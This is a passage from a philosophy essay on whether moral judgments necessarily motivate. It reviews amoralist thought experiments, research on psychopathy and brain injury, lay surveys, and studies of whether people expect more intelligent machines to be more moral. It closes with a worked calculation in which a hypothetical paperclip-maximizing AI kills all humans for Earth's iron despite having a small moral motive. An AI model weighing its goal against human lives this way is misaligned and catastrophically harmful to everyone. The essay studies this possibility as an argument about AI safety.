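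Patrick may still care about other parts of morality, such as repaying his debts. Unrestricted internalism covers every judgment a person makes about what she morally ought to do, so it is false if even this one judgment does not motivate him at all.

The case is easier to believe if Patrick thinks that morality has no authority over him, which Wallace finds the natural reading. It is harder to imagine a healthy man who concludes that he ought to help, all things considered, and has no motivation to do so. Faraci and McPherson suggest that such a person might think that doing what she ought to do would go against everything she cares about most, and find the prospect awful. Few philosophers have tried to develop examples of this sort. Patrick's case therefore threatens internalism about moral judgments much more than it threatens internalism about judgments of what one ought to do, all things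 considered.

### Depression and listlessness

Patrick's critics can say that he never really made the judgment, but this reply is less convincing when someone has acted on a judgment for years and then loses the motivation. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that tiredness, illness or despair can drain a person's desire to pursue what she still believes to be good. Alfred Mele discussed the same phenomenon in 1996 and called it listlessness. In his example, a woman has looked after her ailing uncle for several years because she thinks it is her moral duty. Her husband and children then die in a plane crash, and she falls into a deep depression. She still believes that she ought to help her uncle, but has no motivation at all to do so.

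This woman does not seem to have changed her mind about her duties. Nobody has given her a reason to, and she would probably say that she is failing him. She still knows what "duty" means. If her depression lifts, we expect her to start helping again without having to be persuaded that she should.

Internalists who want to keep the unrestricted thesis can reply that she has some motivation, but so weak that she may not notice it. This is sometimes plausible. If she is relieved to hear that a neighbour has been cooking for her uncle, perhaps she wanted someone to look after him. But her relief might show only that she wants him to be fed, not that she is motivated to feed him herself. And if internalists insist that she must have a motive even when she shows no sign of one, they are inferring the motive from internalism itself. The example then doesn't support their view, though it doesn't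 strictly refute it either.

Smith's exception for practically irrational people covers depression. Bromwich thinks the exception concedes too much. She finds it "very difficult to distinguish" internalism from externalism once internalists allow that someone can sincerely judge that they ought to act and have no motivation to do so. The premise in the combined argument has no exception for depression, and whether a restricted thesis could still support the argument is a separate question.

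Depression does not show that moral judgments depend on a separate desire to be moral. Russ Shafer-Landau, an externalist, thinks that a moral belief can motivate without the help of any desire, but that exhaustion or serious depression can prevent it from doing so. Commenting on Svavarsdóttir's paper, John Skorupski similarly says that other factors can plainly affect how much a moral judgment moves someone, but that this falls well short of showing that the judgment moves her only when she also has a desire to be moral.

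Depressed people are also a poor model for the paperclip maker, because depression tends to weaken all kinds of motivation, and the paperclip maker is strongly motivated to make paperclips. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is closer. A woman has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she judges that she morally ought to. She then decides she has done enough and is no longer motivated to continue, though she still thinks she ought to. She is not depressed or apathetic, and may be enthusiastic about her garden.

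### Using moral words in inverted commas

Hare's reply to cases like Patrick's is that the amoralist uses moral words without making moral judgments. In writing, we can put a word in inverted commas to show that we are using it as other people do. Faraci and McPherson give the example of someone who writes, "Around here, 'justice' involves a remarkable number of public beatings." She means that the local people call the beatings just, not that she thinks they are. If Patrick agrees that he has an "obligation" in this sense, he is telling Virginia what other people would call an obligation, and his indifference is no more surprising than an atheist's indifference to what his neighbours call sacred.

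Some indifferent people surely do speak in this way, but the reply has to cover all of them, and it fits badly with an amoralist who disagrees with everyone around her. Suppose a woman in a slave-owning society works out that slavery is wrong. Her neighbours and her priest say it is permissible, and she tells them they are mistaken, but she keeps her slaves and feels no discomfort. When she says slavery is wrong, she can't mean that people call it wrong, because she knows they don't.

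Hare's defender could say that she is reporting an implication of her neighbours' own principles that they have failed to notice. But she may think their principles are mistaken too. The defender would then have to keep changing what her words are supposed to mean, and her lack of motivation would be the only reason to do so. Svavarsdóttir makes a similar complaint about Patrick. She thinks the inverted-commas reading is not the natural way to understand a moral cynic, and that we should accept it only if we have independent grounds for thinking that nobody can acknowledge a moral requirement without being moved by it.

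### The blind person who uses colour words

Smith has a different reply, which allows that the amoralist is trying to speak for herself. He asks us to imagine a woman, blind from birth, who has a device that lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light. She learns to call ripe tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone who can see. Many philosophers would still deny that she has fully mastered colour words, because she has never seen red.

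Smith thinks amoralists may be in a similar position to the blind woman. They reliably call wrong acts wrong, but they lack the motivation that mastery of the word "wrong" requires. In a sentence Bromwich quotes, he says that at best "they try to make moral judgements but fail". Someone who thinks colour concepts require visual experience will not be impressed by how reliably the blind woman sorts tomatoes, and Smith's point is that internalists need not be impressed by how reliably amoralists sort acts. He does not claim that the comparison proves amoralists fail to make moral judgements.

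The comparison has two weaknesses. First, we have an independent reason to think the blind woman is missing something about red, because if she gained her sight she would learn what red looks like. It is less clear what Patrick would learn about wrongness if he began to care. He might find out how it feels to be indignant, but he already knew that the persecution was unjust, and why. Second, even the blind woman seems to make colour judgments. If she says that stop signs are red, most of us would say that she believes it and is right, whatever else she fails to grasp. Internalists need the stronger claim that Patrick makes no moral judgment at all.

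Smith's comparison is also hard to apply to people who used to care. A man who goes blind at forty still knows what red looks like, and he can judge that his old car was red. By the same reasoning, the aid worker who lost her motivation after twenty years should keep her moral concepts. Richard Joyce describes a more extreme case, based on the Marquis de Sade's character Eugenie, who is well brought up and morally sensitive until a group of libertines corrupts her. She still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. Bromwich doubts that anyone could be attracted to evil as such. But even if Eugenie merely stopped caring, it is hard to see how this would make her forget what "good" and "wicked" mean.

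### Does the amoralist understand what she is saying?

Bromwich thinks internalists have been too defensive. She accepts that someone could apply moral words to the right acts without being motivated, but denies that this shows the person understands the words. On her view, a judgment is genuine only if the person making it understands its content, so externalists need a further argument that amoralists understand the content of their moral judgments.

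Bromwich borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge to show that someone can use a word correctly without understanding the concept. A man she calls Albert speaks good English and applies the word "sofa" as accurately as anyone. But he has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse under any considerable weight. He thinks that most people who remember sitting on them are deluded. Bromwich concludes that Albert doesn't understand the concept, because he denies what is essential to being a sofa. Since the example has nothing to do with morality, she can use it without assuming internalism.

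The example shows that sorting things correctly is not enough for full understanding, but it is weaker evidence that amoralists make no moral judgments. Albert's false beliefs about sofas are still beliefs about sofas, and if he tells a visitor that there is a sofa in the hall, he surely believes it. An amoralist who understood morality as badly as Albert understands sofas could therefore still judge that he ought to help a stranger. Kauppinen allows for this by distinguishing minimal from full competence with moral concepts. He thinks that people with minimal competence can have moral beliefs that do not motivate them, even if rational people with full competence are always motivated by theirs.

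Patrick also says nothing odd about morality, whereas Albert says very odd things about sofas, as Bromwich recognises. If Patrick's opinions are normal, he lacks only a disposition to act on them. Shafer-Landau objects that internalists can count this as a failure to judge only by assuming that moral judgments must motivate. Bromwich answers that they can appeal to a wider theory. A non-cognitivist, for example, can infer that Patrick has made no moral judgment because he has no desire-like attitude in favour of helping.

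This inference does not beg the question if the non-cognitivist has other grounds for the theory. But rejecting the example then depends entirely on those grounds, and an externalist will treat Patrick as evidence against the theory. Bromwich aims only to show that internalists can coherently reject the example, and the argument succeeds in this, but it gives undecided readers no reason to reject it.

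### Moral discoveries by an amoralist

The charge of incompetence is especially hard to sustain if the amoralist is good at moral reasoning. Suppose a hospital appoints a woman to its ethics committee for her sharp mind. She notices that the hospital's rule for allocating kidneys treats two groups of patients differently for no good reason. Her colleagues object, she answers them, and after some weeks they all agree that the rule is unfair. She has never cared about any of this and took the job for the salary.

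We would naturally say that she discovered that the rule was unfair. But if internalism is true, she did not judge that she ought to vote against it, even though her argument convinced her colleagues that they ought to. They can explain their new view only by repeating her reasons, and they ask her when they are unsure how the argument applies to livers.

An internalist can compare her with an atheist who is an expert on canon law. He may work out that the law forbids a certain marriage, and convince a bishop of it, without thinking that God forbids anything. He knows what follows from the Church's rules, and perhaps the woman on the committee knows only what follows from her colleagues' standards. The comparison works well if morality is nothing more than the standards people hold, but less well for a moral realist, who thinks there is a further fact about whether the rule is unfair. The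 atheist denies that there is a divine command behind canon law, whereas the woman may believe in the further fact as firmly as her colleagues do. Anyone who makes the combined argument has to be a realist, so they can hardly use this comparison to explain her away.

### Why conceivability has not settled the dispute

Shafer-Landau argues that amoralists are conceptually possible because we can surely conceive of them. Internalists reply that we conceive only of someone who seems to make moral judgments. We can imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number to great applause, but it does not follow that there could be one. Robert Johnson, in another commentary on Svavarsdóttir's paper, raises a similar doubt about Patrick. Svavarsdóttir's story reports that Patrick agrees with Virginia but does not give their conversation, much as Lewis Carroll reported a cat that vanished except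 for its smile without describing what that would look like. Johnson thinks we cannot know that the story is coherent until someone fills in the details.

Svavarsdóttir tried to avoid a clash of intuitions by arguing about the burden of proof. She treats Patrick's behaviour as something to explain. Externalists can consider both the hypothesis that he judges sincerely but has no motivation and the hypothesis that he has a hidden motive. Internalists have to rule out the first in advance. She holds that anyone who excludes a hypothesis that is not obviously defective has to justify doing so. *Svavarsdóttir's Burden* (2012) finds the argument especially interesting because it promises to break the deadlock without relying on intuitions about amoralists.

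Bromwich tries to turn the argument against externalists with the case of Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who agrees with Virginia and is moved to help. Bromwich says externalists exclude the hypothesis that Patricia's judgment necessarily motivated her. But this hypothesis is just internalism applied to Patricia, and everyone who rejects a theory excludes it in that sense. Externalists can still accept, as Shafer-Landau does, that her judgment moved her without help from any other desire. They deny only that it would have to do so in every possible case.

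Johnson's better answer is that we judge hypotheses by how well they explain a whole pattern of cases. If internalism best explained the general pattern of moral motivation, its defenders could reasonably look for another explanation of one exception. He also argues that externalists can't explain why Virginia tells Patrick about his obligations. Patrick plainly has no desire to be moral, Johnson says, so she must think that moral considerations have motivating power of their own. But when she mentions his obligation in the story, he has said only that strangers don't interest him, and many people who feel little for strangers do care about their duty. Once he makes clear that he doesn't care about duty, she talks instead about how little he would have to give up.

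Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Internalists Beware*, explain why intuitions about people like Patrick are a poor guide. Both used to share the internalist intuition that someone who doesn't care at all whether he hurts others does not really think it wrong. They ask us to consider the "cynical hypothesis" that nobody has ever had a genuinely moral motive. On this hypothesis, people do what they think right only to appear moral to others and to themselves, and they sincerely mistake this desire for a concern with morality.

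Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues give some support to the cynical hypothesis. Participants had to assign a pleasant task and a boring one to themselves and another person, and they could toss a coin in private to decide. Of those who did not use the coin, 90 per cent took the pleasant task, and so did 90 per cent of those who said they had tossed it. When participants sat facing a mirror, the figure among those who tossed the coin fell to 50 per cent. Björnsson and Francén Olinder still think the hypothesis is probably false, but they need only claim that it could turn out to be true.

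If it did turn out to be true, they argue, we would conclude that moral opinions motivate people differently from how we had supposed, not that nobody had ever thought anything wrong. When people stopped believing in magic powers, they concluded that there were no witches, because magic powers were the reason for calling anyone a witch. But our interest in each other's moral opinions would largely survive the cynical discovery. People would still give familiar reasons for these opinions, use them to condemn each other, and adjust their behaviour to avoid condemnation. So it is conceptually possible for a whole species to have moral opinions and no moral motivation.

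Björnsson and Francén Olinder explain the opposite intuition with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If explorers found reptiles in a remote jungle that looked exactly like tigers, we would say that they were not tigers. This doesn't show that the concept of a tiger rules out reptiles, because if we learned that all the animals we have ever called tigers were reptiles, we would say that tigers had turned out to be reptiles. We reject the jungle animals because they differ from the tigers we know. Similarly, we may deny that Patrick makes moral judgments because he differs from the people we know, whom we assume to have moral motives. The "deviance fallacy" is their name for mistaking this sense of difference for a discovery about what the concept allows.

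In *Internalists Relax*, Ridge (2018) defends internalism against them and agrees with those who think that we could not all be amoralists. An internalist who holds that moral judgments consist partly of desire-like attitudes can say that people in the cynical scenario have no such attitudes, and so make no moral judgments. This position is consistent, but it rests on a theory of moral judgment that needs its own defence, which intuitions about Patrick do not provide.

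Externalism isn't established either, because Björnsson and Francén Olinder leave open a kind of internalism that research might support. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and we now deny that a liquid with a different composition could be water, even if it looked just like water. If researchers found that human moral judgments consist partly of motivating attitudes, we might likewise decide that Patrick's opinion is too different to count as a moral judgment.

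That discovery would let internalists keep their view, but it would cast doubt on the knowledge premise. A paperclip-making machine might have states that resembled moral judgments except that they did not motivate it. It could use them to predict which acts people would condemn and to win arguments about ethics. Internalists would say that these states were not moral judgments. Anyone arguing that the machine must have moral motives would then have to explain why greater intelligence would also give it judgments that motivate it.

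## What do psychopathy, brain injury and surveys show?

Patrick is fictional, and philosophers disagree about whether his story makes sense, so some have turned to real people who seem to know right from wrong and not to care, especially psychopaths and patients with injuries to the front of the brain. One real amoralist would refute internalism, because whatever actually happens is possible. But the evidence would have to show that the same person sincerely judges that he ought to do something and has no motivation at all to do it. Studies of humans could not prove internalism, because the thesis also covers agents that are not human.

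### Blair's experiment on psychopaths

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians usually diagnose it with the Psychopathy Checklist, which they score from interviews and from medical and criminal records. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of the condition, compared it to colour-blindness. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, quotes his description of a patient who "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands". Smith similarly compares amoralists to the blind woman. If Cleckley was right, psychopaths make no moral judgments, so they are not amoralists.

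In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair published the experiment that did most to support this view. It relied on a distinction between moral and conventional rules, which children seem to draw from about the age of three. Most children think that talking without raising a hand is all right if a teacher allows it, but most think that hitting is wrong even if she allows it. People also tend to regard moral violations as more serious, and to explain why they are wrong by pointing to the harm they do.

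Blair questioned twenty men in British secure hospitals, ten of whom were psychopaths. Unlike the other ten, the psychopaths mostly did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They also mentioned the welfare of victims less often when they explained why an act was wrong.

Blair expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventional. Instead, they treated conventional rules as moral, and said that breaking them would be wrong even with permission. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, illustrate the pattern with a man who wears pyjamas to a restaurant. Adult psychopaths typically judge this to be as forbidden as hitting a waiter. Blair suggested that the men in his study may have wanted to show that they had learned the rules. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they thought.

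Cima and colleagues add that the scenarios in these experiments were meant for children, and that young psychopaths make the opposite mistake by judging most acts permissible. It is unclear why a lack of emotion would make teenagers too lenient and adults too strict.

Many philosophers nevertheless concluded that psychopaths can't make moral judgments, or at least not normal ones. Sackris lists Smith and Prinz among them, along with Victor Kumar, who says psychopaths make only "proto moral judgments". This conclusion helps internalists, because psychopaths' indifference is not a counterexample to internalism if they make no moral judgments. It also fits the theory that moral judgments consist partly of emotions, which implies that people who feel little when others suffer would have trouble making them.

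In 2002, Shaun Nichols used Blair's result for another purpose, to attack moral rationalism, the view that our capacity for moral judgment comes from reason. Psychopaths seem to reason about as well as other people, but they respond much less to signs of distress. If they are also bad at telling moral wrongs from conventional ones, Nichols argued, then ordinary moral judgment depends on emotion as well as reasoning. This is a worry for anyone who hopes that intelligence alone will lead an agent to moral truths, because an artificial agent might have the reasoning without the emotion. But the argument depends on how strong the evidence is that psychopaths' moral judgment is impaired.

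### Later tests of psychopaths' moral judgment

In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed Blair's task so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of acts, told them that half were moral violations and half conventional ones, and asked them to sort them. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts.

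*Psychopaths and blame* objects that the new task was easier, because the offenders knew how many acts belonged in each group. It also points out that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. A clever person can notice how others use the word "wrong" and sort acts accordingly, whatever his own view. The part of the psychopathy score that covers emotional traits, such as lack of remorse, did predict worse results. The paper suggests that offenders who could not solve the task by cleverness had to rely on their own moral judgment, which their emotional deficits distorted.

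If this explanation is right, we can't use a test of moral classification to determine whether someone makes moral judgments in the sense internalism requires. A very intelligent machine could presumably get full marks on Aharoni's task the way the clever offenders did, by learning how people talk.

Cima and colleagues used moral dilemmas instead. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas about harming someone for the sake of a benefit, usually to other people. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway train kills one person instead of five, and fourteen involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the train. All three groups were more likely to accept impersonal harms than personal ones, and the psychopaths' answers did not differ significantly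 from those of the other groups. Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know what is right and wrong "but simply don't care".

With only 14 psychopaths, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which a personal harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths were 20 to 40 per cent more willing to accept the harm. The men also answered "Would you do it?", which calls for a prediction of their own behaviour rather than a moral judgment.

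Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave moral dilemmas to 102 students. Those with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable. This is better evidence than the Dutch study that moral choice can diverge from moral judgment, although the participants were students, not diagnosed psychopaths.

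Cima and colleagues did ask some moral questions directly, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend, and the psychopaths scored about the same as the other men. They asked these questions to check whether the psychopaths had lied about the dilemmas. It is hard to see how the answers could show this, since a man who wants to make a good impression will presumably say that promises are important.

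In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in a meta-analysis. They found a correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and willingness to sacrifice one person for several in moral dilemmas. They also found a correlation of 0.10 between psychopathy and less developed moral reasoning, measured by tests that ask people to rank reasons for a decision, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Both correlations were statistically significant, but psychopathy accounts for under 3 per cent of the variation in responses to the dilemmas and about 1 per cent in the reasoning tests.

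Even a much larger correlation on the dilemmas would not show that psychopaths make no moral judgments, because some moral philosophers also think one should push the man off the footbridge, and that is clearly a moral judgment. But the meta-analysis did not include the task Blair used, so it does not directly settle the disagreement between his study and Aharoni's.

More recent reviewers mostly doubt that psychopaths have a serious moral deficit. The philosopher Rasmus Larsen thinks the meta-analysis leaves open whether psychopaths differ from other people in this respect, and he cites two other reviews, one from 2020, that reach a similar conclusion. This reading goes slightly too far, because the correlations were statistically significant, though small.

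Sackris says that attempts to confirm the supposed incapacity have largely failed. He thinks this is because people judge moral questions with the same general capacity they use for other questions, so there is no separate moral faculty that psychopathy could disable while leaving the rest of the mind intact. Brain scans have not identified such a faculty either. A 2020 meta-analysis of 25 imaging studies found no reduced activity in psychopaths' amygdala, a region important for fear, although an earlier meta-analysis of many of the same studies had found reduced activity there.

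Some differences seem to be real. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a very robust finding that people with more psychopathic traits give less weight to moral norms in their answers. Much of the evidence for this comes from online surveys of the general public. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports a more specific difference. People with high psychopathy scores judged physical harm much as others did, but they considered threatening to injure someone no more wrong than an act that neither hurt nor frightened anybody. They seem to have missed what is bad about being afraid. So psychopaths probably make recognisable moral judgments about a wide range of acts but have blind spots about others.

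### Are psychopaths completely indifferent?

A counterexample to internalism requires someone who judges that an act is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it, and these experiments provide much less evidence of absent motivation than of intact judgment. Cima and colleagues inferred that their psychopaths did not care about morality from their crimes and their weak emotional responses. In a stress test, the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. But a man who reacts calmly to stress may still have moral motives, and a murderer who judges that killing is wrong may have had some slight motivation to stop, which his anger or greed overcame.

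Psychopathy is also a matter of degree. The Dutch study counted anyone who scored at least 26 out of 40 on the checklist as a psychopath, and many researchers require 30. A group's average result does not show that any member is completely indifferent to morality. To find a real amoralist, a researcher would have to show that a particular man sincerely accepted a particular duty but had no inclination to fulfil it, even when he had nothing to lose by doing so. Svavarsdóttir could write these details into Patrick's story, but none of the experiments tried to establish them about an actual person.

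The research still weakens the internalist reply that psychopaths aren't counterexamples because they don't understand morality. For some years Blair's experiment seemed to provide independent evidence for this reply, but later results have greatly weakened that evidence. An internalist who now says that a psychopath makes no moral judgments will often have to rely on the psychopath's lack of motivation, and the two sides disagree about whether that lack rules out moral judgment.

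### Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex

The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that a clearer counterexample comes from adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. These patients often keep their intelligence, memory and command of language, but begin to run their lives very badly. The best-known of them, whom his doctors called EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from this area when he was 35. Afterwards he could not hold a job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. He still did well on tests of moral reasoning that asked what people in difficult situations should do.

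Roskies thought that patients like EVR make moral judgments in the same sense as everyone else. They acquired their moral concepts normally, long before the injury, and they still use moral words correctly and reason competently about moral problems. This makes them hard to compare with Smith's blind woman, who has never seen red.

Roskies's evidence that moral judgments do not motivate patients with ventromedial damage came partly from their behaviour and partly from skin measurements. When healthy people look at pictures of disasters or mutilated bodies, their palms sweat slightly, and electrodes can detect the change. The patients generally do not show this response. Roskies treated the response as a sign of motivation, and concluded from its absence that the patients know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it.

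Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that Roskies had not shown that the patients hold the moral beliefs they profess. We normally judge what a person believes by what he does and feels as well as by what he says. If a man tells us that the ice is thin and then walks across it, we may doubt that he believes it. What these patients say is evidence that they hold moral beliefs, but their actions and skin responses may be evidence that they don't.

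Roskies answered that Cholbi had given no good reason to distrust what the patients say about their own beliefs. The patients are not trying to deceive anyone, and the injury doesn't usually make people wrong about what they think. Cholbi's reply does show that an internalist can describe the patients consistently. But someone undecided about internalism would probably believe what EVR says about his own beliefs, just as we believe him about ordinary facts such as his address.

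Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine raised a more damaging objection in 2008. They think that internalism is about first-person judgments, in which someone concludes that she herself ought to do something in her current situation. The tests of moral reasoning asked EVR what somebody else should do, such as the man whose wife needs a drug. A patient might answer such questions very well and yet seldom reach any first-person moral judgment. If he walks past a neighbour who has fallen on the pavement, perhaps it never occurred to him that he ought to stop, in which case there was no moral judgment that failed to motivate him.

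The combined argument also depends on first-person judgments, so its defenders can make the same reply. But in making it, they accept that someone could be very good at moral reasoning and rarely apply it to himself, so they would also have to show that a highly intelligent agent could not be like this.

Kennett and Fine also doubted that the skin measurements show a lack of motivation. Patients who did not respond when they only looked at the pictures did respond when the experimenter asked them to describe what they saw, so they had evidently not lost the capacity to respond altogether. A reaction to a gruesome picture also does not measure whether someone is motivated to keep a promise.

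The patients' behaviour is ambiguous too. EVR ruined his own finances, more plausibly because he could not plan well or stick to decisions than because he did not want to be solvent. If he also neglected his duties, the same difficulties might explain it, and he might still have had ordinary moral motives.

Finally, these patients' moral judgments are not entirely normal. Cima and colleagues summarise experiments in which patients with ventromedial damage agreed with healthy people about most dilemmas but were more willing to approve of a personal harm, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, when it would save more lives. These are still moral judgments, but some probably differ from those the patients would have made before the injury.

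The patients have therefore not been shown to be a counterexample to internalism, but they make it harder to believe that people always lose their moral understanding when they stop behaving morally.

### Surveys about amoralists

Other researchers have asked members of the public whether an amoralist is possible. The answers are relevant to philosophers who say that internalism is true because of what everyone, including ordinary people, means by "moral judgment". They are much less relevant to an internalist whose thesis is about what moral judgments consist of.

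In a survey of this sort in his 2002 paper, Nichols told students about John, a psychopathic criminal who has hurt and killed people to steal their money. John has no emotional reaction to hurting others, and he says he knows that it is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and a large majority said that he does. Nichols concluded that the ordinary concept of moral judgment does not require that such judgments motivate every rational person.

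He also took Blair's experiment to show that psychopaths' moral judgment is impaired. That claim is in tension with this conclusion, but both can be true, because the students may have been wrong about what real psychopaths understand. In that case, the survey is evidence only about the students' concept, not about psychopaths.

In a 2013 study of laypeople's intuitions, Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund also found surprisingly little support for the best-known versions of internalism. Up to this point, the surveys seemed to favour externalism.

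Two years later Gunnar Björnsson and four colleagues, including Strandberg and Björklund, reported quite different results when they tried to repeat Nichols's survey. They identified several problems with its design and ran a series of surveys that avoided these problems. They found that people are more willing to say that an unmotivated person *understands* that an act is wrong than that he *believes* it is wrong. A majority of participants seemed to have an internalist conception of moral belief, and the data were compatible with an overwhelming majority having one.

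The change of wording matters because "understands" is easily taken in a weaker sense. An undercover policeman may understand that, in a gang, it is wrong to speak to a rival's sister. He could explain the rule to a new recruit, but he does not believe that speaking to her is wrong. Some of Nichols's students may have meant only that John knows the rules in this way. On the other hand, somebody who says that John does not believe that killing is wrong may mean that he doesn't take its wrongness seriously, as when we say that a lapsed Catholic no longer believes in fasting.

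So the surveys don't settle what the ordinary concept is. Even if every respondent refused to say that John has moral beliefs, they might only be reacting to how unusual he is, which would be a case of the deviance fallacy.

The distinction between understanding and belief also matters to the knowledge premise, because greater intelligence might help an agent understand why people regard an act as wrong without making it believe that the act is wrong.

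### What people expect of intelligent machines

The surveys about John concern one premise of the combined argument, and a more recent set of experiments concerns its conclusion. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants on whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They preregistered all nine, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

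In Study 2a, 353 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence was either very low or extremely high. The description defined "intelligence" as only the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has. This instrumental intelligence is roughly what Bostrom has in mind.

The participants then answered three questions about the agent's moral competence: how much it knows about moral norms, how well it can predict the good and bad outcomes of its actions, and how well it can justify what it does. They also answered three questions about its moral motivation: how concerned it is to avoid harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how fair it is.

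People rated the more intelligent agents higher on both moral competence and moral motivation. The effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, were 0.50 for competence and 0.16 for motivation. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains, after setting aside the variation explained by the experiment's other factors. The agent's intelligence therefore accounted for about half of this variation in the competence ratings and about a sixth in the motivation ratings. By the usual conventions in psychology, both effects are large.

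The first result is unsurprising, since someone good at predicting events should be better at predicting harmful ones. The second is more interesting because participants expected the more skilful agent to care more about other people, even though they knew that "intelligence" meant only skill at achieving goals.

In Study 2b, another 362 people rated the moral motivation of an AI or a human before and after a breakthrough that made the agent much more intelligent. Ratings rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and by 0.56 for the human. The 365 participants in Study 3 were asked directly how the breakthrough would change the agent. They also expected moral motivation to increase, but by about the same amount for the human and the AI. They thought both would become more trustworthy and more dangerous.

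In one of Myers and Everett's studies, making an agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality. They think a halo effect, in which people who learn one good thing about someone assume the rest is good too, can't be the whole explanation. A simple halo effect should be equally strong in both directions.

The experiments have some limits. The participants were mainly British and judged short descriptions rather than machines they had used. The comparison was with an agent of very low intelligence, so someone could think the original OmegaAI was too confused to be concerned about anything without thinking that a superintelligence would care about people more than an ordinary person does. The question about fairness mentioned being unbiased and impartial, which participants may have taken as partly an intellectual skill.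 Some participants may also have assumed that the engineers who built a better machine would have given it better values. Myers and Everett consider this last possibility less likely, because in the stories the improvement came only from a breakthrough in intelligence.

These studies measure what people believe about intelligent agents, and people would give the same answers whether or not a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible. The studies therefore do not support the combined argument. They may help to explain its appeal, and why people who argue for it informally so often move from what an intelligent agent would know to what it would want without giving a reason. Myers and Everett call the belief a "moral illusion" but acknowledge that their results do not show that it is false.

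The results also don't show that the participants were internalists, because they were never asked why a more intelligent agent would be better motivated. A participant might have thought, like Socrates, that knowing the good is enough to make someone pursue it, or just that clever people tend to be considerate. The second view allows for exceptions, so someone who holds it can expect most intelligent agents to be kind and still agree with Nichols's students that John knows killing is wrong and does not care.

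## Do weaker forms of internalism still support the argument?

Few internalists now defend the thesis without qualification. The cases of Patrick, the depressed carer and the aid worker who stopped caring have convinced many of them that a person can make a sincere moral judgment and still not be moved, so they have looked for weaker claims that allow for this. Björklund and colleagues describe much of the debate up to 2012 as a series of these weakenings. The weaker claims matter to the combined argument because, if they allow Patrick to judge sincerely without being moved, they may allow the paperclip maker to do so too.

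### The unconditional form

Let J(x, φ) mean that an agent x sincerely judges that it morally ought to φ, and let M(x, φ) mean that x has at least some motivation to φ. Premise 3 of the combined argument is then:

□∀x∀φ [J(x, φ) → M(x, φ)]

The box stands for "necessarily", ∀ for "for every", and the arrow for "if … then". The formula means that, necessarily, any agent that judges that it morally ought to perform an action has some motivation to perform it. Philosophers call this form unconditional, or simple, because it places no restriction on x. It applies equally to a nurse, a man with severe depression and a machine.

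The formula does not specify how strong the motivation is, and a toy calculation shows why the strength matters. Suppose the paperclip maker scores each option and always takes the one with the highest score. An option gets 100 points for every million paperclips it would produce and one point for every unit of moral value. Moral value may not come in units, but assuming it does makes the comparison explicit. Suppose also that keeping the promise to the supplier has 20 units of moral value and breaking it has none.

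If breaking the promise would yield 50,000 extra paperclips, they are worth only 5 points to the agent, so it keeps its word. If breaking the promise would yield a million extra paperclips, they are worth 100 points, so it breaks its word. The two options score the same at 200,000 paperclips. More generally, let m be the weight the agent gives to a unit of moral value and p the weight it gives to a paperclip. Let ΔM be the amount by which the right option is morally better, and ΔP the number of paperclips the agent would lose by choosing it. The agent does the right thing when

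m × ΔM > p × ΔP

The moral motive always determines the choice when doing right does not mean making fewer paperclips. If two factory sites would yield exactly the same output, but building on one would flood a village, then ΔP is zero. Any m above zero, however small, is then enough for the agent to spare the village. An agent with no moral motive would have no preference between the sites.

The result is very different when the agent has a lot to gain. Suppose each human life counts for 1,000 points, fifty times as much as the promise. Eight billion lives are then worth 8 trillion points to the agent. But the Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²⁴ kilograms of iron, enough for 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips, which together are worth 2 × 10²³ points. If the agent can get the iron only by killing everyone, the paperclips outweigh the lives by a factor of about 25 billion. The agent therefore kills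 everyone, even though it has a real moral motive, as internalism requires.

Greater intelligence would not reliably help. A more capable agent can turn more of what it finds into paperclips, so it tends to give up more paperclips by sparing people. It may also find ways to do right that sacrifice fewer paperclips, such as mining an asteroid instead of the Earth, but this helps only if it cannot mine both. If it can, sparing the Earth still means giving up all of the Earth's iron.

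Some agents might treat moral requirements as limits that no number of paperclips could justify crossing, instead of adding up scores. They would leave the Earth alone. Internalism is compatible with such an agent but gives no reason to expect one.

### Adding a condition

To allow for people like the depressed carer, many internalists restrict the thesis to agents who meet some condition C:

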